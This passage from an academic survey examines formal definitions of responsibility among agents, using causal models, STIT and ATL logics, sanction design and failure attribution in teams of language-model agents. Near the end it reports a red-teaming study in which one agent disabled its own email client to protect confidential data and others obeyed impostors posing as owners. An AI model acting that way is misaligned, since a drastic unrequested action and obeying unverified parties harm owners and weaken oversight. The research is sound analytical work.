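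The opposing view is that a void reveals a badly designed procedure. Shi suggests that a void often means managers have not assigned tasks in an accountable way, and that a second-order void often means the leadership has not defined the managers' roles properly. Braham and van Hees add that when a procedure has no voids, decision-makers have a reason to prevent the harm from recurring. The two views can be combined, since the organisation that designed the procedure may be the group that should answer for it.

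For machines, the design view is more useful, because a manufacturer can change the procedure before anyone gets hurt. If either brake alone could stop the heavy car, diffusion would replace the void, with the driver and the assistant both responsible. If only the assistant's brake could stop it, there would be neither a void nor diffusion, but the only responsible agent would be a machine that cannot be held accountable, which would be a gap in Matthias's sense.

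A responsibility void is not always a design fault. The missile rule leaves nobody responsible for a failure to launch but makes three people responsible for a launch, which is sensible if a mistaken launch is the worse outcome. The heavy car example does the reverse, leaving nobody responsible for a collision, because stopping the car requires everyone's cooperation. A designer who cannot avoid voids can at least require everyone's consent for the dangerous act, so that any one person can stop it.

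## How the formalisms translate into one another and what each costs

The table gives the verdicts for the original car example, where either brake would have been enough. There is an obstacle, the driver is distracted, the detector is broken, and nobody brakes. The second column lists what we keep fixed about the other agents when we judge one of them.

| Responsible if the agent | What stays fixed | Driver | Assistant | Detector |
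|---|---|---|---|---|
| was a but-for cause | Others' policies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| was a cause (modified Halpern-Pearl) | Others' policies, plus any facts the analyst freezes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| was a cause (NESS or CNESS) | Others' policies, link by link | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| was a direct NESS cause | Only the acts in the sufficient set | Yes | Yes | No |
| could have prevented it, given what the others did | Others' acts | Yes | Yes | No |
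| could have prevented it, whatever the others did | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| guaranteed it, if all choices are independent | Nothing | Only with the assistant | Only with the driver | No |
| guaranteed it, if the assistant must obey its equation | The assistant's policy | Only with the detector | Yes | Only with the driver |
| removed the last chance of avoiding it | Earlier moves | No | Yes | No |

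Whether the detector is responsible depends on whether we keep the assistant's policy fixed, in which case a signal would have made it brake.

When agents are independent, an agent who could have prevented an outcome whatever the others did could also have prevented it given their actual acts, and given their policies. But neither of these last two abilities implies the other. The detector could have prevented the collision given the others' policies but not given their acts, while Frankfurt's Jones could have saved Smith given Black's acts but not given Black's policy.

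Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the analyst can freeze some variables, treating them like acts, and let the rest follow their equations, like policies. Freezing nothing gives the but-for test, and freezing every other agent's move gives Sergot's test of prevention. So in a deterministic causal model, a single agent that passes either test is an actual cause.

### Turning a causal model into a game

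Kerkhove and colleagues make the link between causes and strategies exact by building a concurrent game structure from a causal model and one context. The construction has five steps:

1. Divide the endogenous variables into agent variables and environment variables. In the car, the driver, the detector and the assistant are agents, and the collision belongs to the environment.
2. Let an agent move later if its variable depends on another agent's. The driver and the detector move first, then the assistant.
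3. Give each agent one move for every value of its variable. When it is not the agent's turn, it can only do nothing.
4. Send every combination of moves to a new state, which makes the game a tree. The car's tree has one starting state, four states after the first round and eight after the second.
5. In each state, make true whatever the causal model predicts once interventions have set the agents' variables to the moves made so far.

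The agents' equations become a *causal strategy profile*, in which every agent responds to earlier moves according to its equation. If some agents deviate from this profile and the rest follow it, the game ends in the same state that the causal model gives for the corresponding intervention.

So a single agent's conduct is a but-for cause of an outcome if and only if the agent had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome while everyone else followed the profile. Signalling was such a strategy for the detector.

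Other actual causes depend on holding certain facts fixed, so the game has to come from a model that already fixes them. If we fix the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle, Suzy can save the bottle in the resulting game by not throwing.

Kerkhove and colleagues also state these results for coalitions, but their proofs from strategies to causes do not check minimality (AC3). The driver and the assistant could have avoided the collision by both braking, yet the pair is not an actual cause, because each is a cause alone. Considering only the smallest coalitions with a strategy does not fix this. When nothing is frozen, Suzy and Billy can save the bottle only together, but the pair is not a cause, because Suzy's throw is a cause by itself once we freeze Billy's miss. So for coalitions we have to check AC3 separately.

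Another of their theorems covers cases in which all the frozen facts are agents' moves. If there is a cause, the causing agents and the frozen agents together have the strategy in the original game. The converse holds only if the strategy leaves the frozen agents' moves unchanged. For example, two assassins who fire at the same moment could save their victim by both holding fire, yet neither shot is a cause when the other stays fixed.

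The theorems connect causation with the ability to avoid an outcome when the other agents follow known policies, which Baier and colleagues call causal backward responsibility. They do not connect it with ability in the sense of ATL, which requires a strategy that works against every response. ATL formulas used in these games should refer to the final states, because the facts in a state are predictions. In our example, the collision is already true in the starting state, so the formula ⟨⟨driver⟩⟩G¬Col is false there even though the driver can still brake.

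The translation has other limits. The modeller has to know which facts to freeze before building the game, so they cannot use the game to discover causes that depend on frozen facts. Each game covers a single context, and the causal model must be deterministic and acyclic, with finitely many values for each variable. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, suggests grouping values when a variable has infinitely many.

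Kerkhove and colleagues show that the game grows linearly with the size of a table listing each equation's value for every combination of inputs. Modellers rarely write such a table, because the equations are much shorter. With 20 agents and two moves each, the game has more than a million final states, even though the 20 equations may fit on a page.

### Defining prevention through guaranteeing

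In games with simultaneous choices, passive responsibility for *p* is equivalent to *p* ∧ S¬S¬*p*, where S stands for seeing to it. Naumov and Tao trace the idea to Georg Henrik von Wright, who said that an agent forbears from an action if it can take that action but does not. They prove that the equivalence still holds when agents have imperfect information, provided both kinds of responsibility require knowledge.

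Another result is that guaranteeing cannot be defined through prevention and knowledge. The proof uses two games with a single player, Alice. In each game, she can press one of three buttons, and a bell may ring.

| Button | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Always rings | Always rings |
| *b* | Always rings | May ring |
| *c* | May ring | May ring |

In both games, Alice presses *b* and the bell rings, but she guaranteed the ringing only in the first. Yet any statement built only from knowledge and counterfactual responsibility has the same truth value in both games. Alice could have prevented an outcome if *some* button would have ruled it out, and *a* and *c* give her the same powers in both games. Whether she guaranteed the ringing, however, depends on the button she actually pressed.

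A program that can check what agents guarantee therefore needs no extra operator for prevention, but one that can check only prevention and knowledge cannot express guarantees. Shi showed that this does not hold for games in which agents take turns.

Requiring knowledge can remove both kinds of responsibility at once. In an example from Naumov and Tao, at least one rifle in a firing squad holds a blank and nobody knows which. No member is responsible for the death in either sense, because none knows what pulling the trigger will do.

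### Causes and strategies in one language

Karimian and colleagues define both causal and strategic responsibility in the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is a history of the actions performed so far. In their model, all the agents act at once at each step. Karimian (2025) notes in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution* that earlier definitions of causation in this logic covered only agents who take turns.

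To find the causes of an outcome, one works backwards:

1. Find the step that made the outcome true, after which it stayed true.
2. Keep a smallest set of moves from that step that would have been enough, and replace the other moves with waiting.
3. Treat the fact that those moves were possible, and would have this effect, as a new outcome, and find its causes in the same way.

Suppose Suzy needs two throws to break a bottle and Billy, who has a heavier stone, needs one. Suzy picks up her stones, then throws one while Billy picks up his. Later they both throw and the bottle breaks. One of the two causal chains contains Suzy's picking up her stones and her two throws, and the other contains Billy's picking up his stone and his throw. If the bottle had already been broken when Billy threw, his throw would not have been in any chain. The definition therefore handles preemption without holding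 any facts fixed.

A coalition is causally responsible if all its members contributed moves to the same complete chain. It is strategically responsible, in the passive sense, if it could have avoided the outcome while the others followed their strategies. Combined responsibility requires both conditions.

The main example is an attempted murder with a poisoned drink. Two killers each add half of a lethal dose, and a waiter then serves the drink. A guard could intervene but does nothing. The second killer planned to serve the drink if the waiter did not. The outcome is that someone serves a fully poisoned drink without the guard intervening.

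| Coalition | Causal | Strategic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
| The guard | No | Yes | No |

The combined test sensibly clears the waiter, but for a poor reason. The second killer had a backup plan, so the waiter could not have prevented the attempt. Without that plan, the waiter would have passed all three tests while knowing just as little about the poison. The waiter's real excuse is ignorance, which Karimian and colleagues acknowledge their definitions do not yet cover.

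The test also needs a minimality condition. Any coalition that contains a strategically responsible one is also strategically responsible, so the killers and the waiter together pass all three tests. Counting only minimal coalitions for strategic responsibility excludes the waiter. Each killer then passes the combined test individually, since either could have prevented the attempt by withholding half the dose.

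Karimian and colleagues use this example to prove that neither causal nor strategic responsibility implies the other. This is compatible with Kerkhove and colleagues' result that causes and strategies correspond, because the two papers define causation differently. Karimian and colleagues never count doing nothing as a cause. In a causal model, however, the guard's inaction would be a but-for cause of the attempt, so the guard would pass the combined test as well.

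The waiter is a cause in both accounts. In a causal model, this depends on holding fixed the fact that the second killer did not serve the drink. The waiter then has a strategy to prevent the attempt, as Kerkhove and colleagues' theorem requires. Strategic responsibility instead holds the killer's plan fixed.

### What it costs to compute a verdict

Halpern proves that the modified definition of causation is easier to check than the earlier versions. Checking whether a candidate satisfies AC2 is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, because one can guess which variables to freeze and what to change, then compute the result. AC3 requires showing that no such guess works for any smaller set, which is the opposite kind of question. Checking both conditions is complete for a class called D₁, whose problems combine an NP question with one of this opposite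 kind. For a single variable, AC3 holds automatically and the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in NP.

The earlier definitions let the analyst set variables to values they never had, so the analyst must also check that the cause remains sufficient under many other settings. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) proves that the updated 2005 definition is complete for D₂, the corresponding class one level higher. It also reports a proof by Eiter and Lukasiewicz that the original 2001 definition is NP-complete if every variable has two values. With more values, it is complete for Σ₂, the class of questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some condition holds?"

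These results describe the worst case, and checking can be much easier in simpler models. Engineers use fault trees to show how component failures combine into a system failure. For these trees, *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that one can check the modified definition in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. Checking the two earlier definitions remains NP-complete. For general causal models, *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) turns the check into a logical formula and uses specialised programs to find solutions to it.

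In STIT logic, the main complexity results concern satisfiability, the question of whether any model makes a formula true. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) shows that, for formulas about individual agents, this problem is NEXPTIME-complete with two agents and remains in NEXPTIME for any number. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponential time to check a solution.

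When formulas can describe groups and there are more than three agents, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) attributes this result to Herzig and Schwarzentruber. It also shows that a version of group STIT in which each agent has a bounded number of actions translates into a logic that needs only finite models.

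Undecidability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove general laws about group responsibility automatically. We can still judge a particular accident, because that only requires checking a formula in a model we already have. If the model is finite, we can go through its histories one by one.

ATL is mainly useful for this second task, called model checking. If the agents always know the current state, we can check whether a coalition can avoid a collision forever by starting with all the collision-free states and repeatedly removing any state from which the coalition has no joint move that guarantees the next state is among those remaining. Each round removes at least one state or ends the search, so the search takes time polynomial in the size of the graph.

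This method fails for uniform strategies, because a move that is safe in one state may be unsafe in another that looks the same to the agent. If a strategy depends only on the agent's current information, we can still guess a whole strategy and check it quickly, so the question is in NP. The question becomes harder if agents can remember everything they have observed, since a strategy may then have to cover an unlimited number of histories.

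For the probabilistic logic PATL-SR, Mu and Najib prove that model checking is in PSPACE, so it needs only polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time. The result holds for outcomes within a fixed number of steps and for strategies that depend only on the current state. Their algorithm calculates an agent's Shapley share by going through every coalition of the other agents. With 20 agents, there are 524,288 such coalitions, and each requires two calculations of the lowest probability of the outcome.

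| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Checking a cause, original Halpern-Pearl | NP-complete with two-valued variables, Σ₂-complete in general |
| Checking a cause, updated Halpern-Pearl | D₂-complete |
| Checking a cause, modified Halpern-Pearl | D₁-complete, or NP-complete for a single variable |
| Satisfiability, individual STIT | NEXPTIME-complete for two agents |
| Satisfiability, group STIT | Undecidable for more than three agents |
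| Whether a coalition can avoid an outcome, ATL with perfect information | Polynomial in the size of the graph |
| The same, with uniform strategies that use only current information | In NP |
| Model checking, PATL-SR | In PSPACE |

The rows are not a ranking, because their tasks and inputs differ. A polynomial-time method for ATL may take longer on a graph with a million states than an NP-complete check takes on 20 equations.

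### What each approach needs from the modeller

Computing time may be a small part of what the formalisms require. Tests that hold policies fixed require knowing how agents would have responded to events that never happened, which is easier to find out for a program than for a person. Tests that hold only acts fixed don't require this knowledge, but they miss any responsibility that works through another agent's response.

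The next table compares the approaches on this and other points.

| | Structural causal models | STIT logic | Game theory | ATL | Situation calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Order of dependence, or a variable for each moment | One moment of choice, unless extended to strategies | Turns, in extensive-form games | Built in | Built in |
| Knowledge | Added as probabilities | Added as an operator | Situations that an agent cannot tell apart | Uniform strategies | Missing from the responsibility definitions |
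| Chance | Added as probabilities | Added as weights on possible worlds | Chance moves | Needs a probabilistic version | Missing from the responsibility definitions |
| Indirect causation | Yes | Only with added causal structure | Only if the others' policies are fixed | Not in the standard definitions | Yes |
| Omissions | Causes, often too many | Choices like any other | Choices like any other | Moves like any other | Never causes, but can make an agent strategically responsible |
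| What the modeller supplies | Variables, equations and often a view of what is normal | Each agent's options and the histories they leave open | Players, strategies and outcomes, plus actual policies for causal tests | States, moves, transitions and what each agent can distinguish | When each move is possible and what it changes |
| Main computing problem | Searching for facts to freeze | Proving general laws about groups | Number of strategy combinations | Size of the graph, and uniform strategies | General reasoning in first-order logic is undecidable |

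## Use in machine ethics and norm enforcement

A STIT model lists each agent's options and the histories those options leave open. To state duties in STIT logic, a designer only has to add a value for each history. John Horty used such values in 2001 to define what an agent ought to do.

### From choices to duties

Engineers usually specify machines in temporal logic, which describes what will happen or must happen. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, explain that this is not enough for duties, because agents sometimes fail to do what they ought to do, whereas whatever must happen does happen. Horty's logic can distinguish a car that will change lanes from one that can, one that sees to it that it does, and one that ought to.

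The definition of obligation has three steps:

1. One action *dominates* another if, for every combination of the other agents' choices, every history it leaves open is worth at least as much as every history the other action leaves open, and the reverse is not true.
2. An action is *optimal* if no available action dominates it.
3. The agent *ought to see to it that p* if every optimal action guarantees *p*.

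An agent has permission to see to it that *p* if it has no duty to see to it that *p* is false.

This definition produces few duties when every option has a drawback. When the car's detector is silent, driving on is better if the road is clear and braking is better if it is not, so neither dominates and both are optimal. Driving on does not guarantee safety, so the assistant has no duty to avoid a collision.

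### What a self-driving car ought to do

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. They formalise four of the six rules and find the other two too vague.

One rule is that right of way is given, not taken. An obvious formalisation is that a car ought to see to it that it does not proceed unless everyone else has given way. But if the car is skidding and cannot help proceeding, this becomes a duty to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore replace it with a duty to ensure that if the car does not have right of way, it does not proceed. This has the same problem, because it is equivalent to a duty to ensure that the car either has right of way or does not proceed. When the car cannot avoid proceeding, it again has a duty to make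 sure it has right of way.

They also criticise RSS for making a car responsible only for accidents in which it is directly involved. A car that keeps braking may cause the driver behind to brake too, and a third car may then hit the second. They use the STIT principle that refraining from refraining is the same as doing to argue that RSS permits the first car to facilitate this accident. The worry is reasonable, but they equate facilitating an accident with guaranteeing it. If the third driver could have stopped in time, the first car did not see to it that there was an accident. A causal definition would express the objection better.

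Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a program that checks whether a controller has a given duty, and tested it on a controller for joining and leaving a motorway. In the first model, the car had no duty to avoid a collision at the next step in any state where a collision was possible, because another car could always hit it. They then changed the model so that a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield. When yielding was the only optimal action, the car had a duty to avoid a collision. When they changed the values to make refusing to yield optimal, the car no longer had that duty and was permitted to drive aggressively.

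A designer can use such a check to find out whether a car's values commit it to yielding. But it would be odd to conclude that a car with reckless values has no duty to avoid collisions, so a regulator would have to set the duty independently of those values and then check that the car acts on it.

*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives automated procedures that decide whether a formula about duties is valid and produce a certificate for the answer. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Dennis and colleagues ranked an autonomous system's available plans by ethical principles and verified that the system chooses the highest-ranked one. This guarantee depends on the quality of the ranking and of the available plans.

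### Duties for agents that learn

A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy that maximises its expected reward. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) therefore replaces dominance with expected value and makes duties depend on the agent's whole policy rather than its next action. With the utilities used earlier to test the car assistant's intentions, only driving on is optimal. Driving on carries a 0.0003 chance of a collision, so the assistant ought to keep that chance below 0.001 but has no duty to reduce it to 0.

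The main example is a drone that carries a heart to a hospital in high winds. It gains 10 points for each step at the hospital and loses 1 for each step elsewhere, and 30% of its moves go in the wrong direction. The designers want it to avoid a children's playground with probability at least 0.75. The policy that earns the most reward almost always crosses the playground, so the methods adjust it in small steps. One method always follows the average of two directions of change, one that increases reward and one that makes avoiding the playground more likely. Another alternates between them, increasing reward only while the drone meets the requirement.

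| Policy | Expected reward | Chance of avoiding the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Best for reward alone | 142 | Near 0 |
| Average of the two directions | Just under 110 | Near 1 |
| Alternating directions | Almost 120 | About 0.75 |

The alternating method reduces the reward by about 15%, but about one flight in four still crosses the playground, which is the most the duty allows. The result is acceptable only if someone has good reasons for choosing 0.75.

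In this logic, the drone has no duty to avoid the playground, because its optimal policy is to fly across it. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain such cases by distinguishing two rewards, an explicit one for the agent's mission and an implicit one that underlies its duties. A home-care robot's mission might be to help with medication, a shower and breakfast as quickly as possible, while its duties include serving breakfast after the shower on most days. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the most mission reward among those that satisfy the duty. It finds a local optimum, so a very different policy might earn more mission reward.

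In another experiment, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had agents learn to move around random grids behind a *shield*, a filter that blocks any action that would violate a duty. Agents that pursued only reward never took a forbidden action behind the shield, but without it their average chance of meeting the requirement would have been below 0.2. A shielded agent's clean record may therefore show auditors only that the shield worked.

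Checking duties is feasible for fairly large models. In a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, each duty took 21 to 25 seconds to check. It is harder to obtain a model of this kind that accurately represents a neural network's behaviour.

### Whom to sanction

Even when a system has been checked in advance, someone must still decide how to respond to a violation. A definition of responsibility can be used to select whom to sanction, and agents that expect sanctions have a reason to adapt their behavior to that definition.

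The heavy car stops in time only if the driver and the assistant both brake. Suppose braking costs an agent 1, a sanction costs 5, and we ignore collision damage. We can sanction each agent that contributed to a collision under the NESS test, or each agent that could have prevented it given what the other did. The table shows one agent's costs.

| | The other brakes | The other drives on, and we sanction contributors | The other drives on, and we sanction those who could have prevented it |
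|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive on | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If we sanction every agent that contributed to a collision, each agent does better by braking, whatever the other does. If we sanction only agents that could have prevented the collision, neither is sanctioned when both drive on. Two agents that expect each other to drive on will therefore both do so, because this responsibility void gives them an incentive not to brake.

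Sanctioning those who could have prevented a harm can also work better than sanctioning those who caused it. Suppose a guard watches two people poison a drink. If doing nothing never counts as a cause, only the first rule gives the guard a reason to intervene. But that rule also rewards agents for giving up the power to prevent harm. For example, a manufacturer could remove an emergency brake so that its machine can never be found to have been able to stop. To discourage this, we have to count the decision to remove the brake as a missed chance to prevent harm, or make it someone's task to keep a working brake.

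A sanction on a machine matters only if it affects what the machine optimises, as in Mu and Najib's model, where vehicles lose utility for bearing responsibility. Otherwise, the sanction has to be imposed on someone who can change the machine.

### Tasks and accountability in teams

Assigning tasks beforehand narrows the list of people and machines to sanction. In *Multiagent Task Coordination as Task Allocation Plus Task Responsibility*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues assign each task to a smallest group that has a uniform strategy for completing it. In their example, three siblings organise a picnic. If the parents ask Alex to prepare the food, Bob is not responsible for its quality, even if he can cook. The same rule would excuse the Queen for not watering the neighbour's plant, because she was not assigned that task.

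The paper suggests using degrees of responsibility to set penalties. It also proves that no group has a rational reason to abandon its task, but the proof assumes that agents prefer to complete the tasks they can. Sanctions are needed when that assumption fails, so the theorem does not help design them.

Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, define an accountable team as a smallest one for which three things are true:

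- the task was not complete when it was due;
- the team had received the task;
- at some point after receiving it, the team had a strategy for completing it.

One example is a vaccination project that needs six units of vaccine. Three delivery agents can carry five, three and two units. The first and second agents are assigned the delivery task as a team, with the first and third as a backup team. No vaccine arrives. If the injection team was due to be assigned its task only after delivery, it is not accountable for the missing injections.

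They calculate individual shares by dividing accountability equally between the accountable teams and then equally within each team, so the first agent gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. They prove that these shares are Shapley values, and their method is much faster than the usual calculation. The picnic paper's method also uses Shapley values, but it would give 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 because it assigns a coalition the full value of 1 if it contains any responsible team. The newer method assigns a coalition 1/2 for each team it contains. The first agent's share of a €1,200 penalty would be €600 under the newer method and €800 under the picnic paper's.

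Neither method accounts for what each agent actually did. Suppose the first agent delivers all five of its units and the other two deliver nothing. The task is still incomplete, both teams are accountable, and the first agent has the largest share. A penalty based on these shares would be heaviest for the only agent that did its part. Penalising only members whose own failures contributed to the team's failure would be fairer, but it also requires a causal test.

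### Finding the component to repair

Engineers can use the same kind of calculation to decide what to fix. When a system violates a specification, a verification tool can return a *counterexample*, a run that ends in a bad state, but the run may be too complex to show which component is at fault. In *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024) rank components by Shapley value, calculated from which sets of components could have kept the system out of the bad states. For each set, the method assumes that the other components repeat their actual behaviour while the run follows the counterexample, and try to bring about a bad state if the run departs from it. The components can be program modules, individual actions, or groups of states, such as those that share a position in the code.

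In one example, Rebeca installs ordinary glass in a window when she could have installed rock-proof glass. Ada and Julia can each throw a rock, and Ada breaks the window. Rebeca's responsibility is 2/3, and Ada and Julia have 1/6 each. Julia gets the same score as Ada without having done anything, because she might have thrown a rock if Ada had not. An engineer could correctly conclude from this ranking that changing the glass would help most, but the ranking would be a very poor basis for punishment.

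The ranking also depends on which components have a choice in the model. A module that always has only one possible next step scores 0, even if its code contains the error. In the car case, if the assistant follows its fixed program and the detector can either signal or stay silent, the driver and the detector score 1/2 each. If the assistant can ignore a signal, the detector again scores 0. An engineer trying to find the broken detector needs the model in which the assistant's program is fixed.

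The calculation takes much longer as the number of components grows, but large state spaces are less of a problem. Baier and colleagues therefore recommend grouping states into a small number of meaningful components.

### Which agent made the team fail?

Developers now build teams of language-model agents and want to know which agent to fix when a team fails. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of annotated failure logs from 127 such teams. A method tested on it has to identify the agent most accountable for the failure and the step where the error occurred.

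*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a similar test. *Agent-level accuracy* is the proportion of failed runs in which a method names the same agent as the annotators, and *step-level accuracy* is the proportion in which it names the same step. A more lenient version of step-level accuracy also accepts nearby steps.

These measures assume that each failure has one responsible agent and one decisive step. The car's collision has three but-for causes, so a method that named the detector would score 0 if the annotators had chosen the driver. In a responsibility void, there may be no correct individual to name.

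*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that each failure has a single correct attribution. It found that language models attribute failures well when researchers sample several answers and compare them with several human perspectives. The models' reasoning also scored highly for agreement with human annotators' reasoning, although another language model did the scoring.

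Perfect agreement with annotators would show only that a model's judgments about the logs match those of people. Testing whether an agent caused a failure requires correcting the agent's action and running the system again.

### Records that can support a verdict

Any such test needs a good record of what happened. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing information it should have kept private. To reach a verdict, an auditor needs to know

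- what the agent did;
- the context, including retries and approvals;
- whether the action complied with policy;
- who or what was responsible;
- whether anyone could have altered the record.

If a policy requires approval before an agent uses a tool, but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. A log may also record that one agent retrieved private data but not that another agent had given it the task.

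Nian and colleagues found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source projects, which suggests that many systems lack even the basic conditions for an audit. Checking actions before they run and keeping records that reveal tampering added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, go further and propose a formula for responsibility. They first assign every component to the person or organisation that developed, deployed or maintained it. A party's causal contribution is then

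Pr(harm in the actual run) − Pr(harm if we remove or neutralise the party's decisions)

The party's responsibility is proportional to this contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and 0 otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring.

This combines causation with the knowledge a party should have had, so nobody can escape responsibility by avoiding safety tests. But it is a but-for test, so if two parties each do enough on their own to cause the same harm, both have a contribution of 0 and the institutions bear all the responsibility. Proportionality also fixes only the ratios between the parties, so three equal contributors could each bear 1/3 of the responsibility, or 1/6 each with half left to institutions.

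### Owners, users and agents

In some cases, several parties could plausibly be responsible. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The paper distinguishes an agent's *owner*, who configures it, from *non-owners*, who only interact with it, and from the *provider* of its language model.

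In one of the eleven main case studies, an agent tried to protect confidential information but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the information was gone. A but-for test could identify four parties as causes. The agent chose a disproportionate response, the person who raised confidentiality prompted it, the owner let the agent control the account without a suitable tool, and the provider trained the model. To distinguish their responsibility, we need to know what each could have foreseen and what each had a duty to do.

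In other cases, agents obeyed non-owners or people impersonating the owner. An agent that sees only a displayed name cannot tell the owner from a convincing impostor. Its only safe uniform strategy is to refuse both, which would make it useless. Whoever could have added a way to verify the owner's identity is a better candidate for responsibility than the agent.

### What the formal models need

Applying the formal definitions to such agents is difficult for three reasons.

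Most definitions of responsibility need a list of available actions, which is impractical to write for an agent that can run any command and install new software. An auditor can make a workable list by considering only the points where the agent affects something outside itself, such as sending a message or deleting a file, and asking whether it could have refrained from acting. This list may omit a better alternative.

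Second, applying a causal definition requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Engineers can replay a run with one action changed, but language models often respond differently to the same input. Even with 100 replays of each version, the standard error of the estimated difference in the probability of harm can be as high as 0.07, so small contributions can't be distinguished from chance. Replaying may also be impossible if the original run involved other people.

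Third, tests that hold policies fixed must use the policies the agents had when the failure occurred. Shapira and colleagues' agents could edit their own memory and operating instructions, so an investigator would have to restore both to their state just before the failure and use the same version of the language model.

The most practical tests at present check compliance with simple rules, such as requiring approval before a payment. They require a complete record of what happened but no account of what else might have happened. They can establish that someone breached a duty, as in Du and Chen's system for tracing harm to commands, but not that the breach affected the outcome.

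### Does scoring machines let people off?

One might object that assigning responsibility to machines diverts attention from the developers and operators who made the important decisions. A score for the car's assistant looks objective, and a company could use it to present a bad design decision as a machine's mistake. The objection applies directly to benchmarks that test only whether a method can identify the agent in the log that was at fault. Even a method with perfect accuracy on such a benchmark would not identify a manager who skipped a test, because it chooses only among the agents in the log.

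One reply is that these people can also be agents in the model. Hu and colleagues assign responsibility to people and organisations from the start, and Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" only for human and institutional accountability.

Some definitions of responsibility clear the people behind a machine even when the model includes them. Suppose we add the car's manufacturer, which could have installed a second detector. If we hold the assistant's policy fixed, a signal from that detector would have made the assistant brake. The manufacturer could therefore have prevented the collision, and it shares responsibility equally with the driver, the assistant and the first detector. If responsibility instead requires being able to prevent the collision whatever the others did, the manufacturer is not responsible, because the assistant could have ignored the second signal too. Developers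 act early and mostly through the way their machines respond, so a definition that treats those responses as free choices will often clear the developers.

If the model included the option of never selling the car, the manufacturer would be responsible even under the stricter test, but it would also be responsible for every collision that the car's absence would have prevented. A better solution is to hold the machine's policy fixed and include the manufacturer's specific duties, such as testing for silent faults. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject models that contain only machines, but not all formal models. A regulator could require any model a company uses to explain an accident to include the people who designed, approved and operated the system.
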